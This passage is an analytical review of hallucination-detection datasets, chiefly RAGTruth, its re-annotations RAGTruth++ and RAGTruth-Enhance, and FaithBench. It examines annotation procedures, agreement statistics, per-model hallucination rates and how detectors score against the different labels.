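Niu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional vendor at $25 an hour rather than using crowd workers, and required good English and a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related field. They don't report the total hours or cost. Each annotator saw the source and all six answers on one page, marked the hallucinated spans and chose a type for each. This layout saves rereading the source, and an annotator who found an invented delivery service in one answer would know to check the other five for it.

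Two annotators labelled every answer independently. If their labels differed considerably, the answer went to a third review. Niu and colleagues don't explain how large the difference had to be, or whose span boundaries they kept when the difference was smaller.

The two annotators were consistent on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. Neither figure includes a correction for chance. For answers, a rough correction is possible if 91.8% is the share on which both annotators gave the same yes-or-no label. In the finished corpus, 43.1% of answers contain a hallucination. If each annotator flagged that share, chance agreement would be

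0.431² + 0.569² = 0.51

and kappa would be (0.918 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 0.83.

This probably overstates agreement somewhat because, as with FRANK's two collections, mixing models and tasks with very different hallucination rates makes a high kappa easier to reach. Calculating chance agreement separately for each model and task lowers kappa to about 0.74, which is still good agreement for this kind of work.

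The span figure of 78.8% is much harder to interpret, because Niu and colleagues don't define it. It could be the share of spans that overlap at all, the share with identical boundaries, or a character-level F1, and it may or may not require the spans to have the same type. It would be remarkably high if boundaries had to be identical, but if any overlap is enough, about one span in five had no counterpart.

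It is also unclear how the 78.8% figure treats answers that neither annotator marked. Suppose it is an average over answers, and these count as perfect agreement. Given the 91.8%, both annotators would have marked nothing in roughly 53% of answers and something in 39%. Their spans in that 39% would then need to match only about two-thirds of the time to produce the 78.8% average.

### Where the hallucinations are

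The annotators found hallucinations in 7,664 answers and marked 14,289 spans.

| Task | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 |
| Business descriptions | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 |
| News summaries | 5,658 | 29.8% | 2,072 |
| All | 17,790 | 43.1% | 14,289 |

Business descriptions are about a third of the answers but contain 65% of the labelled spans. Niu and colleagues attribute many of these to how models handled the record's format, particularly times and attributes such as wifi or parking. Baseless information was more common than conflict overall, especially in question answering.

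The models hallucinated in 27.6% of their summaries of recent news and 30.9% of their summaries of the older CNN/DM articles. The recent articles were little more than half as long on average, so the comparison doesn't show whether models hallucinate more when summarizing events they could not have learned about in training.

Hallucination rates varied even more between models than between tasks. The table gives the share of each model's answers that contain a hallucination, calculated from the paper's counts.

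| Model | Questions | Businesses | News | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |

(The paper lists 48 hallucinated GPT-4 answers to questions, but its totals imply 42, which would make the rate 4.2%.)

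The four open models account for 93% of all spans, while GPT-4 produced only 485. A detector trained on RAGTruth therefore learns mostly from the mistakes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, with few examples from a stronger model.

Longer answers contained more hallucinations. Niu and colleagues sorted the answers in each task into three groups by length. In question answering, the average number of hallucinated spans per answer rose from 0.21 in the shortest group to 0.87 in the longest. Most of this increase is because longer answers have more room for errors. Judging by the middle of each length range, the longest answers to questions were about 3.5 times as long as the shortest and had about four times as many spans. In the business and news tasks, the number of spans grew more slowly than the number of words, so longer texts had fewer hallucinations per word. Each group also includes answers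 from different models, and a wordy model that hallucinates often would produce the same pattern.

Hallucinations were concentrated towards the end of the answer in question answering and news, but in business descriptions many appeared in the first half, where the models listed attributes.

### Statements that may be true, and empty fields

Niu and colleagues labelled two kinds of disputed statement as hallucinations but flagged them so that others could decide differently.

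The first flag, "implicit_true", marks statements that the source doesn't contain but that may well be true. A model might name a local officer when the article doesn't, or write that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues counted these as hallucinations because models often get detailed facts wrong, partly from outdated knowledge, and because models in RAG applications are usually told not to add unsupported facts. The flag applies to 1,928 spans (13.5% of the total). It is much more common in question answering, where it covers 28.9% of spans, than in business descriptions (9.8%) or news (8.4%), probably because the questions are about daily life, which the models already know a good deal about.

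A developer who accepts correct background knowledge in answers could ignore all 1,928 flagged spans, but would presumably also overlook some false statements, because the flag only means that a statement may be true.

The second flag, "due_to_null", marks statements that treat a missing value as a "no". Some Yelp fields contain "null", meaning no value is recorded, and the models often treat this as "no". If the wifi field is null, for instance, a model may write that the restaurant has no wifi. A real "no" usually appears in the records as "False" or "No", so Niu and colleagues treated null as unknown and labelled such statements as evident baseless information. They account for 1,642 spans, or 11.5% of all spans and 17.7% of those in business descriptions.

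Ignoring the flag changes which of OpenAI's models looks better at this task. Empty fields account for 209 of GPT-4's 354 spans in business descriptions (59%), but only 69 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 384. With these spans included, GPT-4 does slightly worse, with hallucinations in 28.1% of its descriptions compared with 26.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Without them, GPT-4 has 145 spans left, so at most 145 of its 1,033 descriptions (14.0%) would still contain a hallucination. For GPT-3.5-turbo, removing 69 spans can clear at most 69 descriptions, which leaves at least 203 (19.7%) with a hallucination.

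Both readings are reasonable. A blank wifi field does not establish that a restaurant has no wifi, so the description could mislead a customer who relies on it. But the prompt that asked for the descriptions never explained what null meant, although the prompts that Niu and colleagues later gave to detectors did.

Together the two flags cover up to a quarter of all spans, depending on how many spans carry both. That is a large share for two policy decisions to affect, and the flags cover only disputes that the team anticipated.

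### Detectors trained on the labels

Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs for testing, 150 from each task. The 2,700 answers to these inputs form the test set, and the other 15,090 are for training. The paper describes the selection as random, but the test answers contain noticeably fewer hallucinations. Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate is 51.8% in the test set and 61.8% in the whole corpus, and the other three models for which the paper gives a test rate also have lower rates in the test set. A ten-point gap is unlikely to be chance with 450 inputs, and the paper doesn't explain it.

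In the first results, Llama-2-13B outperformed GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model in general, after a single pass through the labelled training set. Llama-2-13B reached an F1 of 78.7 for whole answers and 52.7 for spans, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4-turbo, given a prompt that described conflicts and baseless information, scored 63.4 and 28.3. It found 60.9% of the text the annotators had marked, but they had marked only 18.4% of the text it flagged.

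Niu and colleagues also used the trained detector to choose between answers. For each test input, they took one answer from Llama-2-7B and one from Mistral-7B. A randomly picked answer contained a hallucination in 52.4% of cases, and picking the answer with fewer detected spans reduced this to 41.1%. When they accepted only answers with no detected spans, the rate fell to 19.3%, but 122 of the 450 inputs had no acceptable answer.

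Later detectors improved on these scores, often with smaller models. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a text classifier that takes the source, the question and the answer, and estimates the probability that each word or word fragment of the answer is hallucinated. Neighbouring fragments with a probability above 0.5 become one span. They ignored the four error types and trained only on whether text was hallucinated. Their larger version has 396 million parameters, about one thirtieth the size of Llama-2-13B, and scored 58.9 for spans and 79.2 for answers. RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had reached 83.9 for answers in 2024 but had no published span score.

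*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to code and the output of software tools, using a model with 2 billion parameters. The model scored 81.8 for answers and 57.4 for spans on RAGTruth, so the broader training did not help it locate errors there.

The highest span score so far comes from Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*. They first trained a model with 4 billion parameters on examples, then had it practise on 10,000 training answers. When its spans matched the human labels poorly, a larger teacher model sometimes pointed out the faulty step in its reasoning and asked a guiding question without revealing the answer. They stopped practice on an answer once the span F1 passed 0.6, partly to keep the model from learning to reproduce annotation errors. Tested without the teacher, the model scored 63.3 for spans and 84.8 for answers. With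 only the first stage of training, it scored 58.7 and 84.7, so the practice helped it mark spans more accurately but made almost no difference to how accurately it flagged answers.

| Detector | Reported | Answer F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 2024 | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 2024 | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| RAG-HAT | 2024 | 83.9 | – |
| LettuceDetect-large | 2025 | 79.2 | 58.9 |
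| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 2026 | 81.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 2026 | – | 42.9 |
| o3, prompted | 2026 | – | 51.8 |
| SOPO-4B | 2026 | 84.8 | 63.3 |

Small differences in this table don't mean much. Niu and colleagues did not publish their code for scoring spans, so Kovács and Recski wrote their own. RAGTruth also has no official development set for tuning detectors. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes taking 1,800 answers out of the training data to make one, and leaves out business descriptions. The overall score also depends on the averaging method. LettuceDetect-large scores 64.4 on questions, 60.0 on businesses and 44.6 on news, for a mean of 56.4, but pooling all the characters before calculating F1 gives 58.9. Dong and colleagues had to recalculate the overall scores of an earlier detector, RL4HS, because its developers had used the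 mean.

A detector can also get a good overall score just by recognizing the task, because business descriptions contain hallucinations so often. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They compared a rule that flags every business description and nothing else with ReDeEP, a leading detector that examines a model's internal activity as it writes. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. On Llama-2-7B's answers, the rule scored 0.71 and the two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.73 and 0.75. Within business descriptions alone, where recognizing the task doesn't help, ReDeEP scored 0.40.

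Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame the corpus for this, since Niu and colleagues reported their results task by task. But even a score for a single task needs a baseline. GPT-4-turbo's answer-level F1 on business descriptions is 78.3, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%, but a program that flagged every description would do about as well.

Detectors trained on RAGTruth also lose much of their advantage on other corpora. In *SHAM-Bench*, the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B had a span F1 of 0.87 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.84 on its news summaries, but between 0.32 and 0.44 on four sets of summaries and answers from other corpora. GPT-5-mini, which was only prompted, did worse on RAGTruth but better on three of the other four sets. *SHAM-Bench* averages F1 over answers and gives full marks when a detector correctly leaves a clean answer unmarked, so the 0.87 is not comparable with the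 scores in the table above. Hallucinated words are rare in RAGTruth's news summaries, and the trained model still marked few words where hallucinations were common. The other corpora also follow different labelling rules, so some of the drop may come from differences in what counts as an error.

The same problem affects the comparison with newer general-purpose models. GPT-5 is far more capable than Llama-2-13B, yet its span F1 in the tests by Dong and colleagues is ten points lower. It found 71.1% of the text the annotators had marked, but only 30.7% of what it marked matched their spans. One possible reason is that the prompts Dong and colleagues published don't define hallucinated spans or mention that null means unknown, whereas a trained detector can learn both conventions from thousands of examples. Some of GPT-5's extra marks may also be real errors that the annotators overlooked,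 since *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the original labels miss a substantial number of hallucinations.

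## What re-annotating RAGTruth found

Two groups re-examined RAGTruth's test answers for hallucinations that the original annotators left unmarked, and both found many. A higher count doesn't prove that the original annotators missed errors, because re-annotators can also add spans by splitting one error into several or by requiring more support for each statement.

### Two relabellings

Blue Guardrails released RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*) in 2025. It covers 408 test answers from two of RAGTruth's three tasks, question answering and news summaries. Two annotators reviewed the answers independently. The number of labelled spans rose from 86 in the original to 865, or from an average of 0.2 per answer to 2.1.

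Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, relabelled nearly the whole test set, business descriptions included, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. It has 2,675 answers, 25 fewer than the full set. (The missing ones are probably the 25 answers to questions that *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also leaves out.)

To save labour, Yu and colleagues first had a language model judge every answer and flag those where it disagreed with the original label. It flagged 1,546 answers, or 58%. Two of the authors then reviewed each flagged answer independently and settled their differences by discussion. Yu and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5% of these cases stayed in dispute, but not how often the two reviewers agreed before discussion.

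The other 1,129 answers kept their old labels. Yu and colleagues spot-checked 70 of them and found over 98% correct, which means at most one was wrong. That is reassuring, but one error in 70 is compatible with a true error rate of about 7%, or roughly 80 wrong labels. *LEMON* (2026), which had a language model label new answers under RAGTruth's instructions, offers some further support for keeping the old labels. The model mainly erred by flagging too much, and clear misses were rare.

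The same finding raises a question about the flagged answers, because a model that flags too many answers should often be wrong about the ones it flags. Yet Yu and colleagues report that the model flagged 1,546 answers and that the new labels differ from the old on the same number. If both figures are right, the reviewers never sided with the original annotators. The wording may be imprecise. If it isn't, the reviewers may have leaned towards the model, since they knew it had flagged every answer they reviewed.

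### How many answers changed

Re-annotation in RAGTruth-Enhance multiplied the number of answers with a marked hallucination by 1.68 and the number of marked spans by 3.1. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of the answers that now have at least one span. If no answer lost all its spans, the number of answers with a marked hallucination rose from about 990 to about 1,670, or from 37% of the set to 62%.

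Yu and colleagues give only span counts for RAGTruth++, but we can work out the number of hallucinated answers from their published detector scores. On whole answers, SelfCheckGPT has a precision of 0.843 and a recall of 0.143, and a detector from the company Vectara has a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.269. If both ran on all 408 answers, only a total of 301 hallucinated answers (74%) yields all four rounded figures. The other three detectors' scores fit this total to within 0.001. The original 86 spans were in at most 86 answers, so at least 215 answers, more than half of the sample, were relabelled from clean to hallucinated.

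The number of spans rose tenfold in RAGTruth++ and threefold in RAGTruth-Enhance, but the gap is smaller in spans added per answer, about 1.9 and 1.3. The tenfold rise is so large partly because the 408 answers in RAGTruth++ started with few spans, about half the corpus average for their two tasks. Yu and colleagues don't say which of the six models wrote those answers. By the original count, GPT-4 produced only 0.07 spans per answer in these tasks, so a sample with many GPT-4 answers would have started low. The test set also has fewer labelled spans per answer than the rest of RAGTruth, which may be enough to explain the low start.

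### Splitting explains little

Splitting one long span into three raises the span count, but it can't turn a clean answer into a hallucinated one. It therefore doesn't affect the counts of 676 answers in RAGTruth-Enhance and 215 in RAGTruth++. It could have contributed only to the rise in spans per hallucinated answer. That average rose from 1.68 to 3.1 in RAGTruth-Enhance, or about 1.85-fold. In RAGTruth++ it rose to 2.9, from about 1.5 in the original labels for the same two tasks.

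Even this rise seems to come mostly from extra text. Dividing a detector's span precision by its recall cancels the overlap and leaves the ratio of the two amounts of marked text:

precision ÷ recall = text marked by people ÷ text marked by the detector

LettuceDetect, the classifier that Kovács and Recski trained on RAGTruth's original labels, has a span precision of 91.2% and a recall of 13.5% on RAGTruth++. Dividing precision by recall shows that the new annotators marked 6.8 times as much text as the classifier did. On RAGTruth-Enhance, the ratio is 2.5 (72.7 ÷ 29.4). A detector trained on the old labels presumably marks about as much text as the old annotators did. If so, the amount of marked text grew nearly sevenfold in RAGTruth++ and two-and-a-half-fold in RAGTruth-Enhance, almost as much as the number of spans. Splitting spans doesn't change the amount of marked text, so it can explain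 only a small part of the increase in their number. Some of the new text could still come from drawing wider boundaries around old errors.

### Missed errors or a stricter rule

Looking at what the reviewers added helps separate oversights from changes of standard. Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 new spans in RAGTruth-Enhance into four patterns and a remainder.

| Pattern | New spans | Source | Answer |
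|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 (39%) | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is "a common route to Syria for joining the terrorist group" |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 (25%) | An illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew | It affected "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 (18%) | To sue a magazine, a fraternity would have to establish damages | The fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm" |
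| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 (8%) | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | The plaintiff is "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 (10%) | | |

The missing label in the passenger example is plainly an oversight. The answer implies that 105 people were sick, while the source gives 100, which is a conflict under RAGTruth's own definition. Two annotators could easily have missed it because both numbers in the answer appear in the source.

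The Turkey example is much more debatable. Someone who reads that Turkey is the easiest way into Syria might well accept that it is a common route. Yu and colleagues count the phrase as baseless because the source describes how easy the route is, not how many people take it. Their span also begins earlier, at "had purchased a visa to Turkey", so it covers 88 characters although the dispute is about one phrase. An original annotator could have considered this sentence and decided not to mark it.

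The written rule is no stricter than before, because RAGTruth's "subtle baseless information" already included inferred details and assumptions, which cover most generalizations and inferences. But annotators must use a lot of judgment to apply that definition, and these two patterns make up 56% of the new spans. Some of them are clear errors. For example, the answer about the fraternity also states that it has limited ability to sue because it is not a public figure, which reverses the source's reasoning. The quarter of new spans with numeric or logical errors is therefore the safest evidence that the original annotators missed errors, while an unknown share of the rest depends on how strictly annotators apply the definition.

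The two relabellings don't seem to be equally strict either. By the original labels, 64% of the 900 business descriptions in the test set contain a hallucination. If RAGTruth-Enhance kept those labels, at most about 1,090 of its 1,775 answers from the other two tasks are hallucinated, or 61%. In RAGTruth++, which has only those two tasks, the figure is 74%, even though its answers originally had no more labelled errors than the others. Either the RAGTruth++ annotators demanded closer support, or they caught errors that the language model and the original annotators both missed. Comparing the labels on shared answers would help show which. Yu and colleagues had both sets, and the 408 answers come from the test set that they relabelled, but they don't report how often the labels match.

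A third check found far fewer problems. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four language models judge whether 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks were supported by their accompanying documents. When a model disagreed with the benchmark's label and its reasoning passed three automated checks, two people reviewed the case. The sample included 100 statements from RAGTruth, 50 labelled supported and 50 unsupported. After the review, 50 were labelled supported, 43 unsupported and 7 ambiguous. The simplest reading is that the review changed seven labels from unsupported to ambiguous and left the rest unchanged, although changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

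If annotators had missed errors at the rate that RAGTruth++ implies, several of those 50 supported statements should have been relabelled as unsupported. However, Seo and colleagues had first used a language model to discard statements too vague to verify, and in a separate trial this filter discarded 85 of 100 RAGTruth statements. It may also have removed loose generalizations. They warn against applying their error rates to the full benchmarks.

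The two reviewers initially agreed on only 52% of the 344 statements that reached human review. The most common reasons for ambiguity were incomplete context, such as a document that gives only part of a person's name, and wording with more than one reasonable meaning. People who relabel a corpus have to decide such cases, and if their policy is to mark anything doubtful, they will add many new spans even if the original annotators missed no errors.

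### The effect on measured precision

The new labels show how much precision a detector can lose by flagging real errors that are missing from the original labels. A detector that flagged exactly the 301 answers labelled as hallucinated in RAGTruth++ would have a precision of at most 29% on the original labels, because at most 86 of those flags would count as correct. A detector that matched RAGTruth-Enhance perfectly would have a precision of about 60% (1 ÷ 1.68) on the original labels, so if the new labels are correct, that score can't distinguish a perfect detector from a poor one.

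Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured this effect directly on chatbot answers to medical questions. Their annotators judged whether each section of an answer was true, so the labels measure factuality, not faithfulness. In the first round, annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections. GPT-5, used as a detector, found five of the six but also flagged hundreds of other sections, for a precision of 2%. Medical experts and fact-checkers then ruled on the disputed sections, and GPT-5's precision was 90% against either group's rulings.

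The jump from 2% to 90% is an extreme case. The first set of labels left out every section on which the annotators disagreed, and those sections contained many of the errors. The experts and fact-checkers also read GPT-5's comments before making their final judgements, and Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a convincing but wrong comment could have swayed them. Still, judged by the final labels, a single first-round annotator caught only about a fifth of the errors, which makes it more plausible that RAGTruth's annotators missed many too.

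More complete labels can also expose errors that a detector misses. LettuceDetect's larger version has an answer-level F1 of 0.79 on the original test labels. Yu and colleagues report that LettuceDetect scored 0.68 on RAGTruth-Enhance and 0.37 on RAGTruth++, but they don't specify which version they used. On RAGTruth++, it flagged only about 76 of the 408 answers. Roughly 70 of those flags were right (a precision of 0.921), but its recall was 0.233. Low recall would be expected of a detector trained on labels that missed many errors. Training can't be the whole explanation, because two detectors that only prompt a general language model had even lower recall.

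Label errors can change detectors' rankings as well as their scores. When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements, the small specialized detector MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, behind larger general-purpose models.

### RT4CHART on the new labels

Yu and colleagues relabelled the test set to evaluate their own detector, RT4CHART. It uses a language model, GPT-4o mini by default, to split an answer into separate claims. The model checks each claim against overlapping 25-sentence windows of the source, then against the full source in case the evidence is spread over several windows. RT4CHART flags an answer if any claim is unsupported. Checking all 2,675 answers cost $27.93, or about one cent each.

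The table gives the scores for whole answers. The last row, calculated from the label counts above, is for a program that flags every answer.

| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | Recall | F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| Vectara | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 |
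| MetaQA | 0.941 | 0.216 | 0.352 | 0.853 | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.143 | 0.244 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.286 |
| Flag every answer | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.85 | about 0.62 | 1.00 | about 0.77 |

On RAGTruth++, RT4CHART raises F1 from the best baseline's 0.424 to 0.776, which Yu and colleagues describe as an 83% improvement. A program that flags every answer scores higher still, because three-quarters of the answers count as hallucinated. Such a program is useless in practice, so the comparison mostly shows that F1 is a poor measure when so few answers are clean. The result on RAGTruth-Enhance is more convincing, since RT4CHART clearly beats flagging every answer there and Vectara doesn't.

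The baselines were also fairly weak. MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT were not designed to check an answer against a supplied source, so Yu and colleagues had to adapt them. In a later experiment, they used a plain prompt asking GPT-4o mini to point out the hallucinated spans in each answer. This scored 0.727 on RAGTruth++, which reduces RT4CHART's advantage to about 7%. The plain prompt was far worse at locating the errors, with a span F1 of 0.08 against RT4CHART's 0.40, so splitting the answer into claims seems to help locate them.

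Replacing GPT-4o mini with the larger GLM-4.7 raised F1 from 0.776 to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but lowered it from 0.845 to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance. GLM-4.7 flagged about nine in ten of the RAGTruth++ answers, which helps when most answers are labelled hallucinated but lowers precision when the labelling is more lenient.

RAGTruth-Enhance may also favour RT4CHART, because the same team built the detector and decided the labels, and a language model chose which answers the team reviewed. If that model and the original annotators both missed an error, the answer is still labelled clean. A detector that runs on a similar model will tend to miss the same error, and its output will be scored as correct. Cecil and Freedman saw signs of this in their own data, where fresh runs of GPT-5 whose flags had not gone to the adjudicators scored lower than the original run.

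RAGTruth++ avoids that problem because a different organization labelled it, but that organization, Blue Guardrails, sells a hallucination detector. Its *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested the company's product and six others on 483 answers to pharmaceutical questions, using the PlaceboBench benchmark. It reports that the company's tool classified 94.4% of the answers correctly and that no competitor got above 62.3%. A company that sells a detector benefits from findings that hallucinations are common and that existing tools miss them. That doesn't make its RAGTruth labels wrong. They are public, so a group with no detector to promote could relabel a sample of the 408 answers and see how many of the 865 spans it would also mark.

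## FaithBench: separate labels for harmless and disputed errors

Careful readers would disagree about whether to mark many of the spans that re-annotators added to RAGTruth. RAGTruth's annotators could only mark such a span as a hallucination or leave it unmarked. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Vectara, added a label for errors that a reader wouldn't mind and another for wording that may not be an error.

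The published corpus, from April 2025, has 750 summaries, with ten models each summarizing the same 75 passages. Bao and colleagues had described 660 summaries of 66 passages in a 2024 preprint, but the hallucination rates they reported there are all multiples of 1/61 (GPT-4o's 39.34%, for example, is 24 ÷ 61), so they cover only 610 summaries. The published rates are multiples of 1/75, which matches the number of passages.

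### Passages that divided the detectors

Vectara runs a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often a detector finds hallucinations in their summaries of a fixed set of passages. Bao and colleagues drew on those summaries for FaithBench. The leaderboard's passages came from older collections, including the corpus of Maynez and colleagues (27% of passages) and FRANK (7%). The passages in FaithBench are short, with a median of 184 words.

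Some passages are traps that join facts about two people or things with similar names. In one, "Hourglass" is both a song by the duo Disclosure and an album by James Taylor, and GPT-4o's summary put the song on the album. Another passage describes Brad Wilk, the drummer of Rage Against the Machine, and ends with a sentence about Rage, a German metal band. Mistral-7B treated the two bands as one and wrote that the passage incorrectly described it as German.

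Bao and colleagues reasoned that software can find obvious hallucinations, so people should spend their time on the difficult ones. They ran five detectors on the summaries: Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, Vectara's own HHEM-2.1-Open, and prompted versions of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. A summary counted as "challenging" if the detectors disagreed about it. They kept the 115 passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, so the corpus may include up to three summaries per passage on which all the detectors agreed.

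### Four labels

A summary with no marked spans is "consistent". Otherwise, annotators chose among three labels, one of which has two subtypes. The examples come from the annotators' instructions.

| Label | Definition | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, so a reader accepts or welcomes it | "President Biden visited Japan today" | "Joe Biden was in Japan today" |
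| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination, and people may disagree | The train was late by 2 hours 45 minutes | It was late by "almost 3 hours" |
| Unwanted, intrinsic | The passage contradicts it | "I ate the pizza" | "I tossed away the pizza" |
| Unwanted, extrinsic | The passage doesn't support or imply it, and it isn't factual | "I ordered a pizza from downstairs" | "The pizza is yummy" |

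In RAGTruth, a baseless statement is a hallucination whether or not it is true, but in FaithBench its truth can make it benign. FaithBench's instructions warn annotators not to confuse "faithful" with "factual", yet annotators must judge both to choose a label. The label definitions also have gaps and overlaps. An accurate but unsupported detail that the reader doesn't want is neither benign nor extrinsic. If a summary calls water odorless but the passage describes it as having a smell, the error is intrinsic because it contradicts the passage, and arguably benign because it is true.

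The line between benign and unwanted errors is hard to apply to real summaries too. One passage names the director and writers of *Finding Dory* without saying that it is a film. A model called it a film, and the annotators labelled this benign. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries as of 22 February 2020. A model wrote that the cases were "of the disease", and the annotators labelled this unwanted and extrinsic because the passage doesn't mention a disease. Both additions are true and easy to infer, so the second doesn't fit the definition of an extrinsic error, which can't be factual.

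In a third example, the source says that in 2016 the actress Sheryl Lee "completed the Showtime revival of Twin Peaks (2017)". The model wrote that she reprised her role "in the Showtime revival of Twin Peaks in 2017". The annotators labelled this "intrinsic" because she had finished her part in 2016. But "in 2017" could equally be the date of the revival, which would make the summary correct and "questionable" the more natural label.

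### Eleven annotators and a pilot

Eleven people labelled the summaries. Most were specialists in hallucination detection, and half had published on the subject at major conferences. About half were graduate students and the others were machine-learning engineers. Three were native speakers of English. Bao and colleagues say the labelling took a tremendous amount of labour but don't report hours or pay.

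Bao and colleagues began with a pilot of 30 summaries, each of a different passage, to check that everyone understood the labels the same way. The pilot exposed two problems with the passages. Many sports stories used European sporting terms that the annotators didn't know, which made it hard to judge whether a paraphrase had kept the meaning. Other passages contradicted themselves because of noise in the older collections, so a summary that agreed with one half of a contradiction conflicted with the other. They reviewed all 115 passages and removed 35. During the main labelling they dropped five more because they contained image captions, advertisements and similar noise.

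These removals probably made the labels more consistent, but they also made the corpus less representative of ordinary use, where a reader may well not know the terms in a document.

Two annotators read every summary, and a third read most of them. When an annotator selected words in the summary, a browser tool compared them numerically with each sentence of the passage and shaded the sentences closest in meaning. This helps annotators find facts that the model has reworded. It is less useful for baseless statements, which have no matching sentence, and a strongly shaded sentence could make an unsupported phrase look supported. Annotators gave each span a label and wrote a note explaining why.

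The annotators worked independently in the first round. In the second, they discussed their disagreements, and Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep any label they were confident in.

### How span labels become one label

An annotator may give different labels to different spans in one summary. Bao and colleagues reduce these to a single label by "worst pooling", which takes the most severe one. From least to most severe, the labels are consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted.

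Suppose a passage states that President Biden's train was 2 hours 45 minutes late, and a model writes, "Joe Biden's train was almost 3 hours late, and he was furious." Three annotators might mark it as follows.

| Annotator | "Joe" | "almost 3 hours" | "he was furious" | Pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Benign | Questionable | – | Questionable |
| B | Benign | – | – | Benign |
| C | Benign | Questionable | Unwanted | Unwanted |

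The annotators' pooled labels all differ, although everyone marked "Joe" and two people agreed about the delay. Bao and colleagues pool these labels again across annotators to get the final label, so the summary counts as unwanted only because of C's label.

A single word can make a whole summary unwanted. In the sample record that Bao and colleagues published with the data, the passage lists a "budget" of $160 million for the film *Poseidon*, and Mistral-7B's summary calls this a "production budget". Two annotators marked "production" as an unwanted intrinsic error because a film's budget may also cover distribution and advertising. The label "intrinsic" seems wrong, since the passage doesn't rule out that all the money went on production.

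Pooling by rule does have an advantage over asking people for one verdict on a whole summary, because people seem to forgive one bad sentence among several good ones and worst pooling doesn't. *Averaging Bias* tested whether people's verdicts follow the principle that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Five language models judged every sentence in four benchmarks that have only whole-summary labels. The human labels correlated better with the average of the sentence judgements than with the worst one for all five models in two benchmarks, and for three of the five in the other two. A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

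Worst pooling keeps every false alarm, so a summary with three annotators is more likely to get one than a summary with two. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) pools the same annotations by majority instead. It counts 463 of the 750 summaries as questionable or unwanted, compared with 501 by worst pooling. The difference is small, probably because the annotators had already settled many of their disagreements.

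The order of severity is also debatable, because it ranks wording that may not be an error as more severe than a clear but harmless error. When scoring detectors, Bao and colleagues count questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as clean. A detector is therefore supposed to flag "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes, but accept "Overeating causes obesity" as a summary of "I ate a lot for lunch", which the instructions list as benign.

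### Agreement before and after discussion

Bao and colleagues report three values of Krippendorff's alpha for the pooled labels. Alpha was 0.749 for "consistent" and "unwanted" alone, and 0.582 for a three-way comparison in which "questionable" is separate and "benign" counts as consistent. The third value, 0.679, is harder to interpret because the published paper and the preprint describe it differently. The published paper reports it for a three-way comparison of consistent, benign and unwanted, but the preprint reports it for a two-way comparison that merges benign with consistent. The preprint gives the other two values as 0.748 and 0.58.

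The highest value, 0.749, somewhat overstates agreement, because leaving out the benign label presumably removes disagreements in which one annotator called a summary consistent and another called it benign. As a rough estimate from the final label counts, 0.749 corresponds to raw agreement on about 90% of the summaries it covers, and 0.582 to about 77% of all summaries.

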